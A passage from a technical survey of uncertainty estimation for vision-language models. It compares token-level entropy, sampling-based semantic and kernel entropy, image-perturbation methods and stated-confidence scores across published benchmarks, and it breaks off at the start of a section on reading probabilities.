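In Seifi and colleagues' MM-Vet results, the ranking of four methods changed with answer length. With brief answers, the order was kernel language entropy, token entropy, semantic entropy, P(True). With detailed answers, token entropy and P(True) swapped places, moving two ranks each. The squared differences add up to 8, so Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders is $\rho = 1 - 48/60 = 0.2$. The ranking for brief answers was a poor guide to the ranking for detailed ones, even though the questions, images and models were the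 same.

Clicks have a fixed form, which removes that source of variation, and the rankings in ARGUS were much more stable among open models:

| What changes | Pairs of rankings | Average $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, with the same open model | 24 | 0.79 |
| Open model, with the same dataset | 24 | 0.69 |
| Open model to closed model, with the same dataset | 12 | 0.08 |
| Any two closed combinations | 66 | 0.13 |

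The average over all 120 pairs of open combinations was 0.705. This implies an average of about 0.68 when both the model and the dataset change, hardly lower than when only the model changes. The rankings agree partly because the simple distance measure did badly everywhere. The panel also includes two versions of one token-level score that always rank answers in the same order.

For someone choosing a method, the AUROC lost by reusing an earlier choice matters more. Using SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on hidden states, for every open model would have come within 0.021 of the best AUROC in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was UI-TARS on the easiest screenshots, where SAPLMA was 0.080 below the best. No method was as safe a choice for the closed models. Agreement with the chosen click had the highest AUROC most often, but it was more than 0.12 below the best method in five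 of the 12 combinations.

The average correlation between open and closed models is 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.37. Noise from ranking only eight methods instead of 27 probably doesn't fully explain this low correlation. When Kumar and colleagues restricted the open models to the same eight methods, the average correlation between different open models on the same dataset was still 0.62.

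The average also hides strong correlations in opposite directions. On OSWorld-G, a set of desktop screenshots, the correlation was 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.76 for GPT-5.4. An open model's ranking would have been a good guide for Claude but misleading for GPT-5.4, with no way to tell in advance which.

All 12 comparisons use the same open model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL 72B. On the professional software, sampling methods performed at chance with this model but not with the other open models, so it may not be typical. The comparisons also share only four rankings from that model, so they are less independent than assumed in the interval. The evidence supports testing methods again on a new closed model, but it is too weak to show that rankings never carry over.

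### Why the winners differ

Seifi and colleagues excluded trained probes, which often performed best in ARGUS, and hybrids. ARGUS did not include kernel language entropy, the best single method in Seifi and colleagues' study. So neither study shows whether probes would beat kernel language entropy on questions answered in words.

The probes in ARGUS also had an advantage over training-free methods because they learned from labelled examples of the same model on the same dataset. The main results do not include a probe trained on one set of screenshots and used on another. Seifi and colleagues' comparison is closer to the choice facing a developer who has no labelled examples from the intended task.

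The two studies are easier to reconcile on the methods they share. A pair of coordinates is a very short answer, so the fairest comparison is with the short answers in Seifi and colleagues' study. On those answers, token entropy scored 0.75, semantic entropy 0.73, P(True) 0.69 and verbalized confidence 0.58. In ARGUS, self-report also scored below both token-level and sampling methods on all four open models. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a similar result for two small open models shown degraded images, where token probabilities had an AUROC of up to 0.99 and verbalized confidence was at chance.

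A click still differs from a short answer in words. Many nearby coordinates can be equally right, so a model may spread its probability over several numbers even when it is certain which button to press. The sampling methods allow for this by treating clicks within 50 pixels of each other as the same answer. Semantic entropy in ARGUS therefore groups clicks by distance on the screen rather than by meaning, so its results there are weak evidence about how well it groups written answers.

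Clicks can also be wrong by different amounts, and a near miss may do less harm than a click on an unrelated button. Kumar and colleagues tested how well each method ranked wrong clicks by their distance from the target. The method that did this best also had the best AUROC in only two of the 16 open combinations. When software acts on a user's behalf, the method that best detects errors may therefore be poor at identifying the serious ones.

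Combining different signals had some benefit in both studies, but not a reliable one. In Seifi and colleagues' study, the abstention check helped at every answer length. In ARGUS, averaging two scores that take little compute beat the best single method in 19 of 64 attempts on open models. That is a demanding standard, because the best single method varied from case to case.

Rankings also vary on text, as Xia and colleagues found. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 methods on three older text-only models. The tasks included short factual questions, long articles, and questions about things that do not exist, which the models should have declined to answer. Rankings varied substantially between tasks and models, but several poor methods stayed near the bottom throughout.

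### Which models the evidence covers

Seifi and colleagues used InternVL2, InternVL3.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. The open models in ARGUS include Qwen2.5-VL, which came between the two Qwen generations, but the studies share no models. Newer frontier models have since overtaken the three closed models, and no similarly broad comparison appears to cover their successors.

A smaller comparison, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (October 2026), does not fill the gap. It uses Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the open-weight MiniCPM-o 4.5 to test a new method against self-report, agreement between six samples and a method based on internal states. For each question, the system picks the most common of the six answers and breaks ties using each method's scores. Ties occurred on 28.9% of questions with Gemini and 14.2% with MiniCPM, and on those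 questions different methods could score different answers. Differences in AUROC could therefore partly reflect which answers each method selected, as well as how well it recognised the wrong ones.

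## Token probabilities and entropy

Temperature, answer length and the weight given to each token affect how well token-level scores detect errors on image questions.

### Likelihood and entropy

Take an image $v$, a question $q$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the token at position $l$ is

$$\text{NLL}_l = -\log p(y_l \mid v, q, y_{<l}),$$

and the entropy at that position, summed over every token $w$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, is

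$$H_l = -\sum_{w \in \mathcal{V}} p(w \mid v, q, y_{<l}) \log p(w \mid v, q, y_{<l}).$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of both is the nat.

NLL depends only on the probability of the token the model produced, while entropy depends on the whole distribution. Suppose a model counting cups gives 0.60 to "4", 0.25 to "5", 0.10 to "3" and 0.05 to one other token. The NLL is 0.51 if it answers "4" and 1.39 if it answers "5", but the entropy is 1.03 either way. If the model gave 0.60 to "4" and 0.40 to "5", the NLL of "4" would still be 0.51, but the entropy would drop to 0.67 because the remaining probability would be on one token instead of three.

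Neither score takes account of meaning. A model split evenly between "cup" and "mug" has an entropy of 0.69, even though both words may be right.

To score a whole answer, researchers usually take the mean or the maximum over its tokens:

$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} H_l, \qquad H_{\max} = \max_{l} H_l,$$

and likewise for NLL. The mean measures uncertainty across the answer as a whole, and the maximum picks out its least certain point. If an eight-token sentence about the cups has an entropy of 1.03 at the number and zero everywhere else, its mean entropy is 0.13 and its maximum is 1.03.

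Maximum and mean entropy performed similarly on the short answers in the benchmark by Seifi and colleagues, where maximum entropy had an AUROC 0.02 higher at temperature 1. NLL did slightly worse than entropy, and on ScienceQA, for example, maximum NLL scored 0.03 below maximum entropy.

### What temperature does to entropy

Before it computes probabilities, a model gives each token a raw score called a logit. The temperature $T$ divides the logits $z_i$ before the conversion:

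$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If two tokens have logits that differ by 2, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.88 and 0.12, and the entropy is 0.37 nats. At temperature 0.1, the difference becomes 20, so the less likely token's probability is about two in a billion and the entropy is almost 0.

This matters because systems often answer at a low temperature. Seifi and colleagues generated answers at temperature 0.1, where maximum entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 on short answers. The extra run at temperature 1 raised this to 0.75, with the largest gain on ScienceQA, from 0.59 to 0.79. Coverage at 20% risk on short answers rose from 0.32 to 0.49.

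Tied scores are a likelier explanation for this than small entropies alone. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and with two tokens, a wider gap between logits means lower entropy at every temperature, so lowering the temperature doesn't change the order. But the researchers computed entropy after top-p sampling, a common filter that keeps the most likely tokens until they account for 90% of the probability and drops the rest. At temperature 0.1, a token whose logit is 0.22 higher than that of its only alternative already exceeds 90%, so the filter removes the alternative and the entropy is exactly zero. At temperature 1, the gap has to be 2.2. Many right and wrong answers therefore probably tie at zero when the temperature is low, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5.

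Some errors have zero entropy even at temperature 1. When asked which of four cities was marked on a map, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the wrong one. Its entropy was zero, and ten sampled answers all agreed.

### Why a second run is needed

For a one-token answer, a system could avoid the second run by raising each stored probability to the power 0.1 and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which gives exactly the distribution at temperature 1. This works only if the system stored the probabilities before filtering. The ScienceQA prompt asked only for an option number, so much of the gain there may be available from the first run.

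Longer answers are different because each token changes the distributions that follow. Suppose a model at temperature 0.1 describes a vehicle as "a red bus". At temperature 1 it might sample "blue" instead of "red", and every later probability would then depend on "a blue". Rescaling cannot recover those probabilities because the first run doesn't contain them.

A system could still rescale the distribution at each step of the answer it has already given. That would measure the model's uncertainty only along that sequence of tokens, whereas a second run can also produce a different sequence. Seifi and colleagues treat such differences as part of the signal. They report no results for the rescaled version, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on multi-token answers requires another run.

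### Why the signal fades in long answers

Raising the temperature barely improves token-level scores on long answers. The AUROC of maximum entropy was 0.56 at temperature 0.1 and 0.57 at temperature 1. On MM-Vet questions asked both with and without a request for detail, the request cut maximum entropy's coverage at 20% risk from 0.38 to 0.06.

Averaging entropy over all tokens hides uncertainty about the few that matter. For example, a 100-token description might have 99 tokens with an average entropy of 0.30, mostly from choices of wording, and one token that gives the number of cups. The mean entropy is 0.297 if the model is certain of the number and 0.307 if the entropy at that token is 1.03. Small differences in style between two descriptions could easily change the mean by more than this.

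Taking the maximum avoids the dilution but often selects a token whose uncertainty is unrelated to the image. The choice between starting with "The" or "In" may be more uncertain than anything the answer says about the image, and a long answer has many such choices of wording.

Most tokens also depend little on the image. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) measured how sensitive each token in a VLM's answers was to the image and found that sensitivity was near zero for most tokens and large for a small minority. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) found the same pattern in answers to visual mathematics problems. Words that a reader could not infer without the image depended on it much more than other words did.

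Grammar accounts for many of the remaining tokens, and familiar phrases for others. After "a knife and", a model may give "fork" a high probability whether or not the photograph contains one. If there is no fork, the model makes an error with low entropy. *Not All Tokens See Equally* suggests that invented objects in captions come mainly from such language patterns.

### Weighting tokens by the image

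If only some tokens depend on the image, a score could give those tokens more weight. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, tested this idea on seven open-weight VLMs with 2 billion to 13 billion parameters. Their method, VIG-TUQ, multiplies the entropy of each token by a weight based on two visual signals:

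$$U = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(\alpha D_l + \beta A_l\right) H_l.$$

The method compares the next-token distributions with and without the image, and $D_l$ is the token's share of the total difference across the answer. $A_l$ is the token's share of the model's attention to the image, taken from one layer. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between $D_l$ and $A_l$. A token that depends heavily on the image raises the score only if its entropy is also high.

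The comparison included several scores developed for text. Max-Prob uses token probabilities directly. Token-SAR gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the answer. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) uses a second model to check which alternative tokens would contradict the chosen one, so probability assigned to "mug" need not reduce confidence in "cup".

The four datasets were OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge; VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people; VQA-RAD, which uses radiology images; and AdVQA, which uses questions written to make models answer incorrectly. The table gives AUROC averaged over the seven models and the average time to answer a question and compute the score.

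| Score | OKVQA | VizWiz | VQA-RAD | AdVQA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-SAR | 0.591 | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.564 | 1.56 |
| CCP | 0.625 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.631 | 3.35 |
| Max-Prob | 0.621 | 0.641 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 1.02 |
| Token entropy | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 1.01 |
| VIG-TUQ | 0.653 | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.631 | 1.37 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.690 | 0.682 | 0.656 | 0.646 | 5.68 |

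Visual weighting improved on plain token entropy by 0.019 to 0.042, averaging 0.029, but tied with CCP on AdVQA. The more elaborate text methods did not reliably beat plain entropy, and Token-SAR was worse on every dataset. VIG-TUQ came close to kernel language entropy, a sampling method, in about a quarter of the time. At an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.68, however, many wrong answers still get lower uncertainty scores than right ones.

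Some of the gain comes from tuning. Hoche and colleagues call the method training-free, but in the main comparison they used labelled examples to choose its constants and attention layer separately for each model and dataset. When they used one setting per model for all four datasets, the average gain fell to 0.023. They write that this gain exceeded the standard deviation of either estimate for every model, but Qwen3.5-2B had a gain of 0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.015.

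Attention alone improved on token entropy by 0.023 on average, while the comparison with and without the image improved on it by only 0.001. A developer could therefore leave out the comparison, which needs extra computation, and keep most of the benefit.

Another test supports the explanation for why the signal fades. The researchers ranked each answer's tokens by how much they depended on the image, then computed the mean entropy of each half. The mean entropy of the more image-dependent half gave the higher AUROC for all the models.

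They also hid parts of the image from Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the radiology questions and recomputed the probabilities of its answers. Mean token probability had an AUROC of 0.687 with the full image, 0.629 with a random 10% of the visual tokens hidden, and 0.569 with the 10% that received the most attention hidden. This suggests that token probabilities carry some information about the image. But hiding tokens also gives the model an unusual input, which may account for part of the drop.

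*VAUQ* (2026) scores an answer by combining its entropy with the change in entropy after masking the image regions that received the most attention. A sharp rise in entropy counts as evidence that the answer is better grounded in the image and therefore more reliable.

### Objects named in captions

Captions allow a finer test because researchers can score each named object instead of the whole answer. In *Instruction Lens Score*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs to describe images in detail and checked every object the models named against the image's annotations. For names with several tokens, they used only the first token. The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models on two image collections, COCO, which has 80 object types, and Objects365, which has 365.

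| Score | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Token entropy | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| SVAR (attention to the image) | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| GLSim (similarity of internal vectors) | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Instruction Lens Score | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The Instruction Lens Score, the researchers' own method, relies partly on how strongly the model's internal vectors for the instruction's words predict the named object. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) also found that attention-based scores outperformed entropy and maximum probability on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

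Implementation may substantially affect such comparisons. When Lai and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, NLL had an AUROC of 0.55 and entropy had one of 0.74. If "yes" and "no" held nearly all the probability and the model gave the likelier answer, the two scores would rank the answers almost identically. The gap suggests that probability was spread over other tokens or that the scores came from different positions in the answer.

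A word's position in the caption also helps identify invented objects, because models tend to invent them late in long descriptions. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) found in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* that position alone separated real from invented objects with an AUROC of 0.81 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.67 to 0.72 for four newer models. Lai and colleagues found that NLL reached only 0.65 for LLaVA-1.5 on COCO, though their captions could be four times as long.

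Position may also explain part of why attention outperforms likelihood. When Hsu and colleagues compared real and invented objects at matching positions, SVAR fell to 0.51 on LLaVA-1.5. To account for this, *HaloProbe* (2026) gives its detector each object's position and repetition as separate inputs alongside the model's confidence.

Likelihood and entropy had one advantage over trained probes. They raised fewer false alarms on objects that a caption names without claiming they are there, such as the people in "a bench for people to sit on". Hsu and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of correctly named objects, then measured how many of these harmless mentions it flagged. Negative log-likelihood flagged 16% to 29%, depending on the model, and entropy 16% to 30%, while trained probes averaged 56%. However, a detector that flagged words at random would flag only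 10%, so a low false-alarm rate is not enough to make a detector useful.

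## Agreement between sampled answers

Token-level uncertainty scores rise when a model splits probability between two wordings of the same answer. Sampling methods avoid this by comparing the meanings of several complete answers. They can detect errors when the answers vary, but not when a model misreads an image the same way every time.

### How semantic entropy works

To compute semantic entropy, the system first asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, at a temperature of about 1. A second model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. "There are four cups" and "4 cups" belong together. "A red cup" entails "a cup" but not the reverse, so those two go into separate groups. The last step is to compute the entropy over the $K$ groups:

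$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

The simplest estimate of $p_k$ is the share of the samples in group $k$. Seifi and colleagues instead used the probabilities that the model assigned to the sampled answers, adjusted for length. They note that group shares can replace these probabilities for closed models.

Suppose there are five cups on the table and a model answers ten times. If it answers "4" every time, there is one group with $p_1 = 1$, and the entropy is $-1 \times \log 1 = 0$. If it answers "4" four times, "5" three times and "3" three times, the entropy is

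$$-(0.4 \log 0.4 + 0.3 \log 0.3 + 0.3 \log 0.3) \approx 1.09 \text{ nats}.$$

The highest possible value for ten samples is $\log 10$, or about 2.30.

Ten identical miscounts get the same agreement score as ten identical correct answers. Sampling varies only the output tokens, while the encoder produces the same visual tokens for the same image each time. If those visual tokens leave out a cup half hidden behind a jug, all ten answers start from the same error. Even a model that gives "4" a probability of 0.95 will produce ten identical answers about 60% of the time.

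Drawing more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. In a test with Qwen models by Seifi and colleagues, going from five samples to twenty raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.66 to 0.68 and coverage at 20% risk from 0.18 to 0.27, but used more than three times as much compute.

### When the samples collapse into one answer

Seifi and colleagues counted the groups among ten samples and averaged the counts over their twelve models. The table also shows the AUROC of semantic entropy and of kernel language entropy, the best single method in their ranking by answer length.

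| Benchmark | Answer format | Groups | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Multiple choice | 1.4 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| MMMU | Multiple choice | 2.3 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MM-Vet | Brief, own words | 5.6 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| FSVQA | Sentence | 5.2 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| MM-Vet | Detailed | 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The sampled answers collapse into few groups on multiple-choice questions, where each group is one of the options. The brief MM-Vet answers formed more groups than the detailed ones, so short answers alone do not cause this.

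Having few groups does not necessarily mean a low AUROC. Semantic entropy did best on ScienceQA, which had the fewest groups. Most answers there were right, and the occasional disagreement was a useful sign of error.

The collapse matters more for coverage because all questions with zero entropy are tied. If more than 20% of those answers are wrong, the system cannot answer anything within a 20% risk limit. On MMMU, semantic entropy reached an average coverage of only 0.10.

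Some of these stable errors look easy to avoid. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the larger models, chose the wrong material for a door when the only options were wool and metal, and its semantic entropy was zero.

### Graded similarity instead of groups

Strict grouping can also exaggerate disagreement. Ten answers might describe the same object in increasing detail, such as "a cup", "a red cup" and "a red cup with a handle". Each answer entails the shorter ones, but the shorter ones don't entail it, so the answers form ten separate groups. Semantic entropy then reaches its maximum of 2.30, as it would for ten answers naming unrelated objects.

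Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues developed for text models, keeps track of partial agreement. It treats the answers as points in a network and gives each pair a weight $W_{ij}$. In the version that Seifi and colleagues used, the weight is 2 if the answers entail each other, 1 if only one entails the other, and 0 if neither does. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of each answer's total weight, the method computes

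$$L = D - W, \qquad K = \frac{e^{-tL}}{\operatorname{tr}(e^{-tL})}, \qquad \text{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. The constant $t$, which they set to 0.3, controls how strongly the links pull answers together. These formulas give the following values:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All equivalent | 0 | 0.15 |
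| One object in increasing detail | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Three different counts, split 4-3-3 | 1.09 | 1.84 |
| All unrelated | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy ranks the increasingly detailed descriptions as more uncertain than the three conflicting counts, while kernel language entropy does the reverse. Seifi and colleagues give a similar explanation for kernel language entropy's advantage. When free-form answers scatter over five or six groups, the entropy of the groups no longer separates the questions well, but kernel language entropy's graded weights still do. On multiple-choice questions there is little partial agreement, and the two scores perform almost identically.

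Part of the large gap on brief MM-Vet answers may have another cause. For two of the example errors in the paper, semantic entropy was 2.30 and kernel language entropy was 0.15. The first value implies that all ten sampled answers differ in meaning and the second that they are all equivalent, although both scores were supposed to use the same samples and entailment judgements.

The advantage also did not appear in a second comparison. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested both scores on AOKVQA and OKVQA, two sets of questions that require outside knowledge. Kernel language entropy had the lower AUROC in seven of nine combinations of model and question set. The paper used a different model to judge entailment, which may matter as much as the choice between groups and graded weights.

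### The case for perturbing the image

If identical visual tokens lead to identical answers, changing the image slightly between samples might reveal errors that ordinary sampling misses. Huy and colleagues argue that confident visual features suppress variety in the answers, and that perturbing the image restores it.

They first looked at wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL on VILP, a set of images designed to contradict what the question leads a model to expect. To measure how confident the model was about an image, they converted its final-layer visual vectors into probabilities over the vocabulary and averaged their entropy. They then compared the 20% of cases with the lowest visual entropy to the 20% with the highest. Although both groups contained only wrong answers, semantic entropy was high only in the group with high visual entropy. Adding noise to the images raised semantic entropy in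 the group with low visual entropy.

The average increase in entropy was 0.16 nats, about half of the 0.33 nats added when one of ten identical answers changes. The experiment also included only wrong answers, so it cannot show whether noise helps to detect errors. Noise would not help if it raised the entropy of right answers equally.

The method they propose, Visual Semantic Entropy, scores an answer that the model gives to the original image. It then makes ten copies of the image, adds slight random noise to each, and samples one answer per copy at temperature 1, without changing the question. After grouping the answers by meaning, it picks the most central answer in each group as a prototype, $p_k$, and computes

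$$U = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'}),$$

where $w_k$ is the group's share of the answers and $d$ is the distance in meaning between two prototypes. If every distance were 1, the 4-3-3 split would score $1 - (0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2) = 0.66$. Ten identical answers would still score 0.

Because the method changes both the images and the formula, the researchers tested the two changes separately on AOKVQA. The table gives AUROC.

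| Model | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy with noise | Prototypes without noise | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.702 | 0.761 | 0.711 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.745 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.762 | 0.798 |

Noise alone raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.041 to 0.059, while the prototypes alone added 0.009 to 0.015. On OKVQA, the full method beat semantic entropy by only about 0.01 for three of the four models. Types of perturbation were compared on AOKVQA, the same questions used for this table, so the results may favour the noise that was chosen.

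On misleading images, the improvement from Visual Semantic Entropy varied by model. On VILP, the method raised the AUROC from 0.535 to 0.650 for Qwen2.5-VL but only from 0.660 to 0.665 for Gemma. On altered pictures of familiar things, such as a five-legged dog, the AUROC rose from 0.728 to 0.826 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.700 to 0.776 for Gemma.

It is less clear that the noise works by exposing ambiguity in the image. Huy and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.711 without noise, 0.783 with noise over the whole image, and 0.791 with noise only on the objects mentioned in the question and answers. The higher score for noise on those objects fits their explanation, but noise everywhere except on those objects still raised the AUROC to 0.752, more than half of the gain from noise over the whole image.

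### Two studies that found no benefit

VL-Uncertainty, an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, blurs the image and rewords the question, increasing both changes step by step. It then groups the answers and computes their entropy as usual. Seifi and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on a subset of their data. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 with ordinary sampling, blurred images and the full method, and 0.66 with reworded questions. Coverage at 20% risk fell from 0.19 with ordinary sampling to 0.14 with the full method.

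*VLM-UQBench* compared VL-Uncertainty with semantic entropy computed from ordinary samples in the same run, using four models and three sources of uncertainty. VL-Uncertainty's AUROC was lower by about 0.04 on average. This difference is within the margin of error for a single comparison, but VL-Uncertainty scored lower in ten of the twelve comparisons and tied in one.

| | Huy and colleagues | Seifi and colleagues | *VLM-UQBench* |
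|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | Image noise | Blur, rewording, or both | Blur and rewording together |
| Models | Three open models, 4B to 8B | Open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL series | Two open models (7B and 12B) and two closed Gemini models |
| What the score should detect | Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Poor or ambiguous inputs |
| Change in AUROC from semantic entropy | +0.041 to +0.059 | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.08 to +0.01 |

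The benchmark's result is weak evidence against perturbing the image alone, because the labels record whether the photograph or question was a source of uncertainty, not whether the model answered correctly. If a model confidently misreads a clear photograph, Huy and colleagues want noise to make its answers vary. The benchmark counts that variation against the method because a clear photograph should get a low uncertainty score.

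The benchmark also tested blur and rewording only in combination. Huy and colleagues found that in such combinations, answers tend to vary more with the wording of the question than with the image. They gave models every pairing of several reworded questions and several noisy images, then grouped the answers. In the average group from Qwen2.5-VL, 54% of the answers came from a single wording and 39% from a single image.

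Seifi and colleagues may have found no gain from blur alone because their blur was too weak; rewording cannot explain the result. A very slight blur may leave the visual tokens almost unchanged. Seifi and colleagues used a radius of 0.6 to 1.4 pixels, while Huy and colleagues used 1% of the image size, or about 6 pixels for an image 640 pixels wide. With the stronger blur, Qwen2.5-VL reached an AUROC of 0.749 on AOKVQA, compared with 0.711 for the same score without perturbation.

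The questions and correctness labels also differed. Seifi and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each answer with a reference, but Huy and colleagues do not say how they judged correctness. Neither study compared weaker and stronger blur on the same questions with the same labels, so the cause is uncertain.

One method in the broader comparison by Seifi and colleagues did seem to benefit from noisy images. VASE, by Liao and colleagues, contrasts the groups of answers from the original image with those from a noisy version. Its average AUROC with five samples was 0.71, while semantic entropy averaged 0.68 with five samples and 0.71 with ten. Noise may therefore be more useful for comparison than for adding variety. The evidence suggests that perturbing the image can help, but not that it helps reliably across models and tasks.

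### Combining disagreement with probability

Another way to separate questions whose samples all agree is to use the probability of each answer. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, combine this with the spread of the sampled answers in the model's own internal vectors. For $k$ samples, their score is

$$V = \frac{1}{2k}\log\det\left(\Phi\Phi^{\top} + \epsilon I\right) + \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i).$$

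Each row of $\Phi$ is the model's final-layer vector at the end of one answer, scaled to length 1. The determinant measures the squared volume that these vectors span. This volume is zero when any two vectors are identical and largest when all are at right angles, so answers with different meanings should give a larger volume. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite when answers are identical.

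In the second term, $p_i$ is the probability of the whole answer $i$. If the three counts in the 4-3-3 example had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the average of $1-p_i$ would be 0.66, which is the chance that two random answers differ. Ten identical answers give 0.05 if the answer's probability is 0.95 and 0.01 if it is 0.99, so this term can rank questions that all have a semantic entropy of zero. The constant $\alpha$ balances the two terms and can be set without labelled answers.

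Lau and colleagues tested UMPIRE against uncertainty scores adapted from text methods, using questions about images, audio and video. Length-normalised entropy uses the probabilities of the sampled answers, and Eigenscore uses the spread of their internal vectors. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

| Score | Images (average of five sets) | Audio (Spoken-SQuAD) | Video (Video-MME) |
|---|---|---|---|
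| Length-normalised entropy | 0.677 | 0.766 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.810 | 0.731 |
| Eigenscore | 0.792 | 0.807 | 0.800 |
| UMPIRE | 0.804 | 0.812 | 0.812 |

The adapted text scores all remained useful, and semantic entropy did much better on images than Neighborhood Consistency (average 0.672), a method designed for images. This is good evidence that sampling methods still separate right answers from wrong ones on images, which is the weakest sense of transfer. It is weaker evidence on whether images make the methods worse, because each type of input used a different model and there was no text-only condition. The image results also come from an older model, LLaVA-1.5-13B.

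To test which part of these scores depends on the image, the researchers kept the sampled answers fixed and recomputed each score after adding noise to the image, replacing it with a black one or removing it. The AUROC of UMPIRE, semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy fell, because all three use probabilities that depend on the image. Eigenscore, which measures the spread of the answers, barely changed when the image was removed. This spread therefore provides little more information about how well the answers match the image once they have been sampled.

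Using probabilities also reduces the number of samples needed. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, UMPIRE reached an AUROC of 0.85 with two samples and 0.87 with five, compared with 0.63 for the best single-sample method. But Lau and colleagues acknowledge that UMPIRE cannot detect an error when the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer with high probability, because both terms are then low.

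## Stated confidence and self-checking

Sampling cannot reveal an error that a model repeats every time, but asking the model about its answer sometimes can. Researchers ask for a confidence figure, allow the model to reply "unknown", or show it an answer and ask whether it is true, a method called P(True). These methods perform differently, although papers often group them together. In the benchmark by Seifi and colleagues, confidence figures and "unknown" replies each had an average AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for P(True).

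### What each procedure asks and reads

| Procedure | What the prompt asks for | What the system reads | Access | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | An answer and a confidence from 0 to 100% | The number in the reply | Text | None |
| Abstention | An answer, or "unknown" if the model cannot answer confidently | Whether the reply contains "unknown" | Text | None, or one to check an existing answer |
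| P(True) | Whether a given answer is true or false | The probability of "True" | Token probabilities | One |

Research on text models makes a similar division. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares numeric scores, "I don't know" replies and hedging words such as "might", using short stories that either settle a yes-or-no question or leave it open.

For P(True), Seifi and colleagues used a prompt that Kadavath and colleagues wrote for text models in 2022. It contains the question, a "possible answer" and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The system adds up the probabilities of the different ways to write each option, which gives a total $m_T$ for true and $m_F$ for false, and computes

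$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{m_T}{m_T + m_F}.$$

If $m_T$ is 0.30 and $m_F$ is 0.10, P(True) is 0.75 and the uncertainty score is 0.25. The system has to read the probabilities before any sampling filter changes them, because the filter can push P(True) to exactly 0.5 or 1.

### Why stated numbers rank answers badly

Across the twelve models, 80.7% of the readable confidence figures were at the maximum, whether the answer was right or wrong. The models gave no readable figure in 9.6% of replies. Larger models did not reliably avoid either problem. Qwen3-VL, for example, gave no readable figure in 3.5% of replies at 2 billion parameters and 16.3% at 32 billion.

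So many ties limit how well any score can rank answers. Suppose a model gets 61% of its answers right, the average in the study, and gives 80.7% of them the maximum confidence. Even if every answer with lower confidence were wrong, those would make up only about half of the wrong answers. The other half would tie with the right ones, giving an AUROC of about 0.75. The actual average was 0.60.

Ties also reduce coverage, because a system must accept either all of the answers at 100% confidence or none of them. Stated confidence had an average coverage of 0.33 on short answers at 20% risk, but coverage was 0.90 on the easy ScienceQA questions and averaged about 0.05 on the other two sets.

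Seifi and colleagues assigned maximum uncertainty to replies without a readable confidence figure. This treats a formatting failure as a sign of error, although a model can ignore the requested format and still answer correctly. The choice matters most for InternVL2-2B, which gave no readable figure in 25.9% of its replies.

### Reading a probability instead

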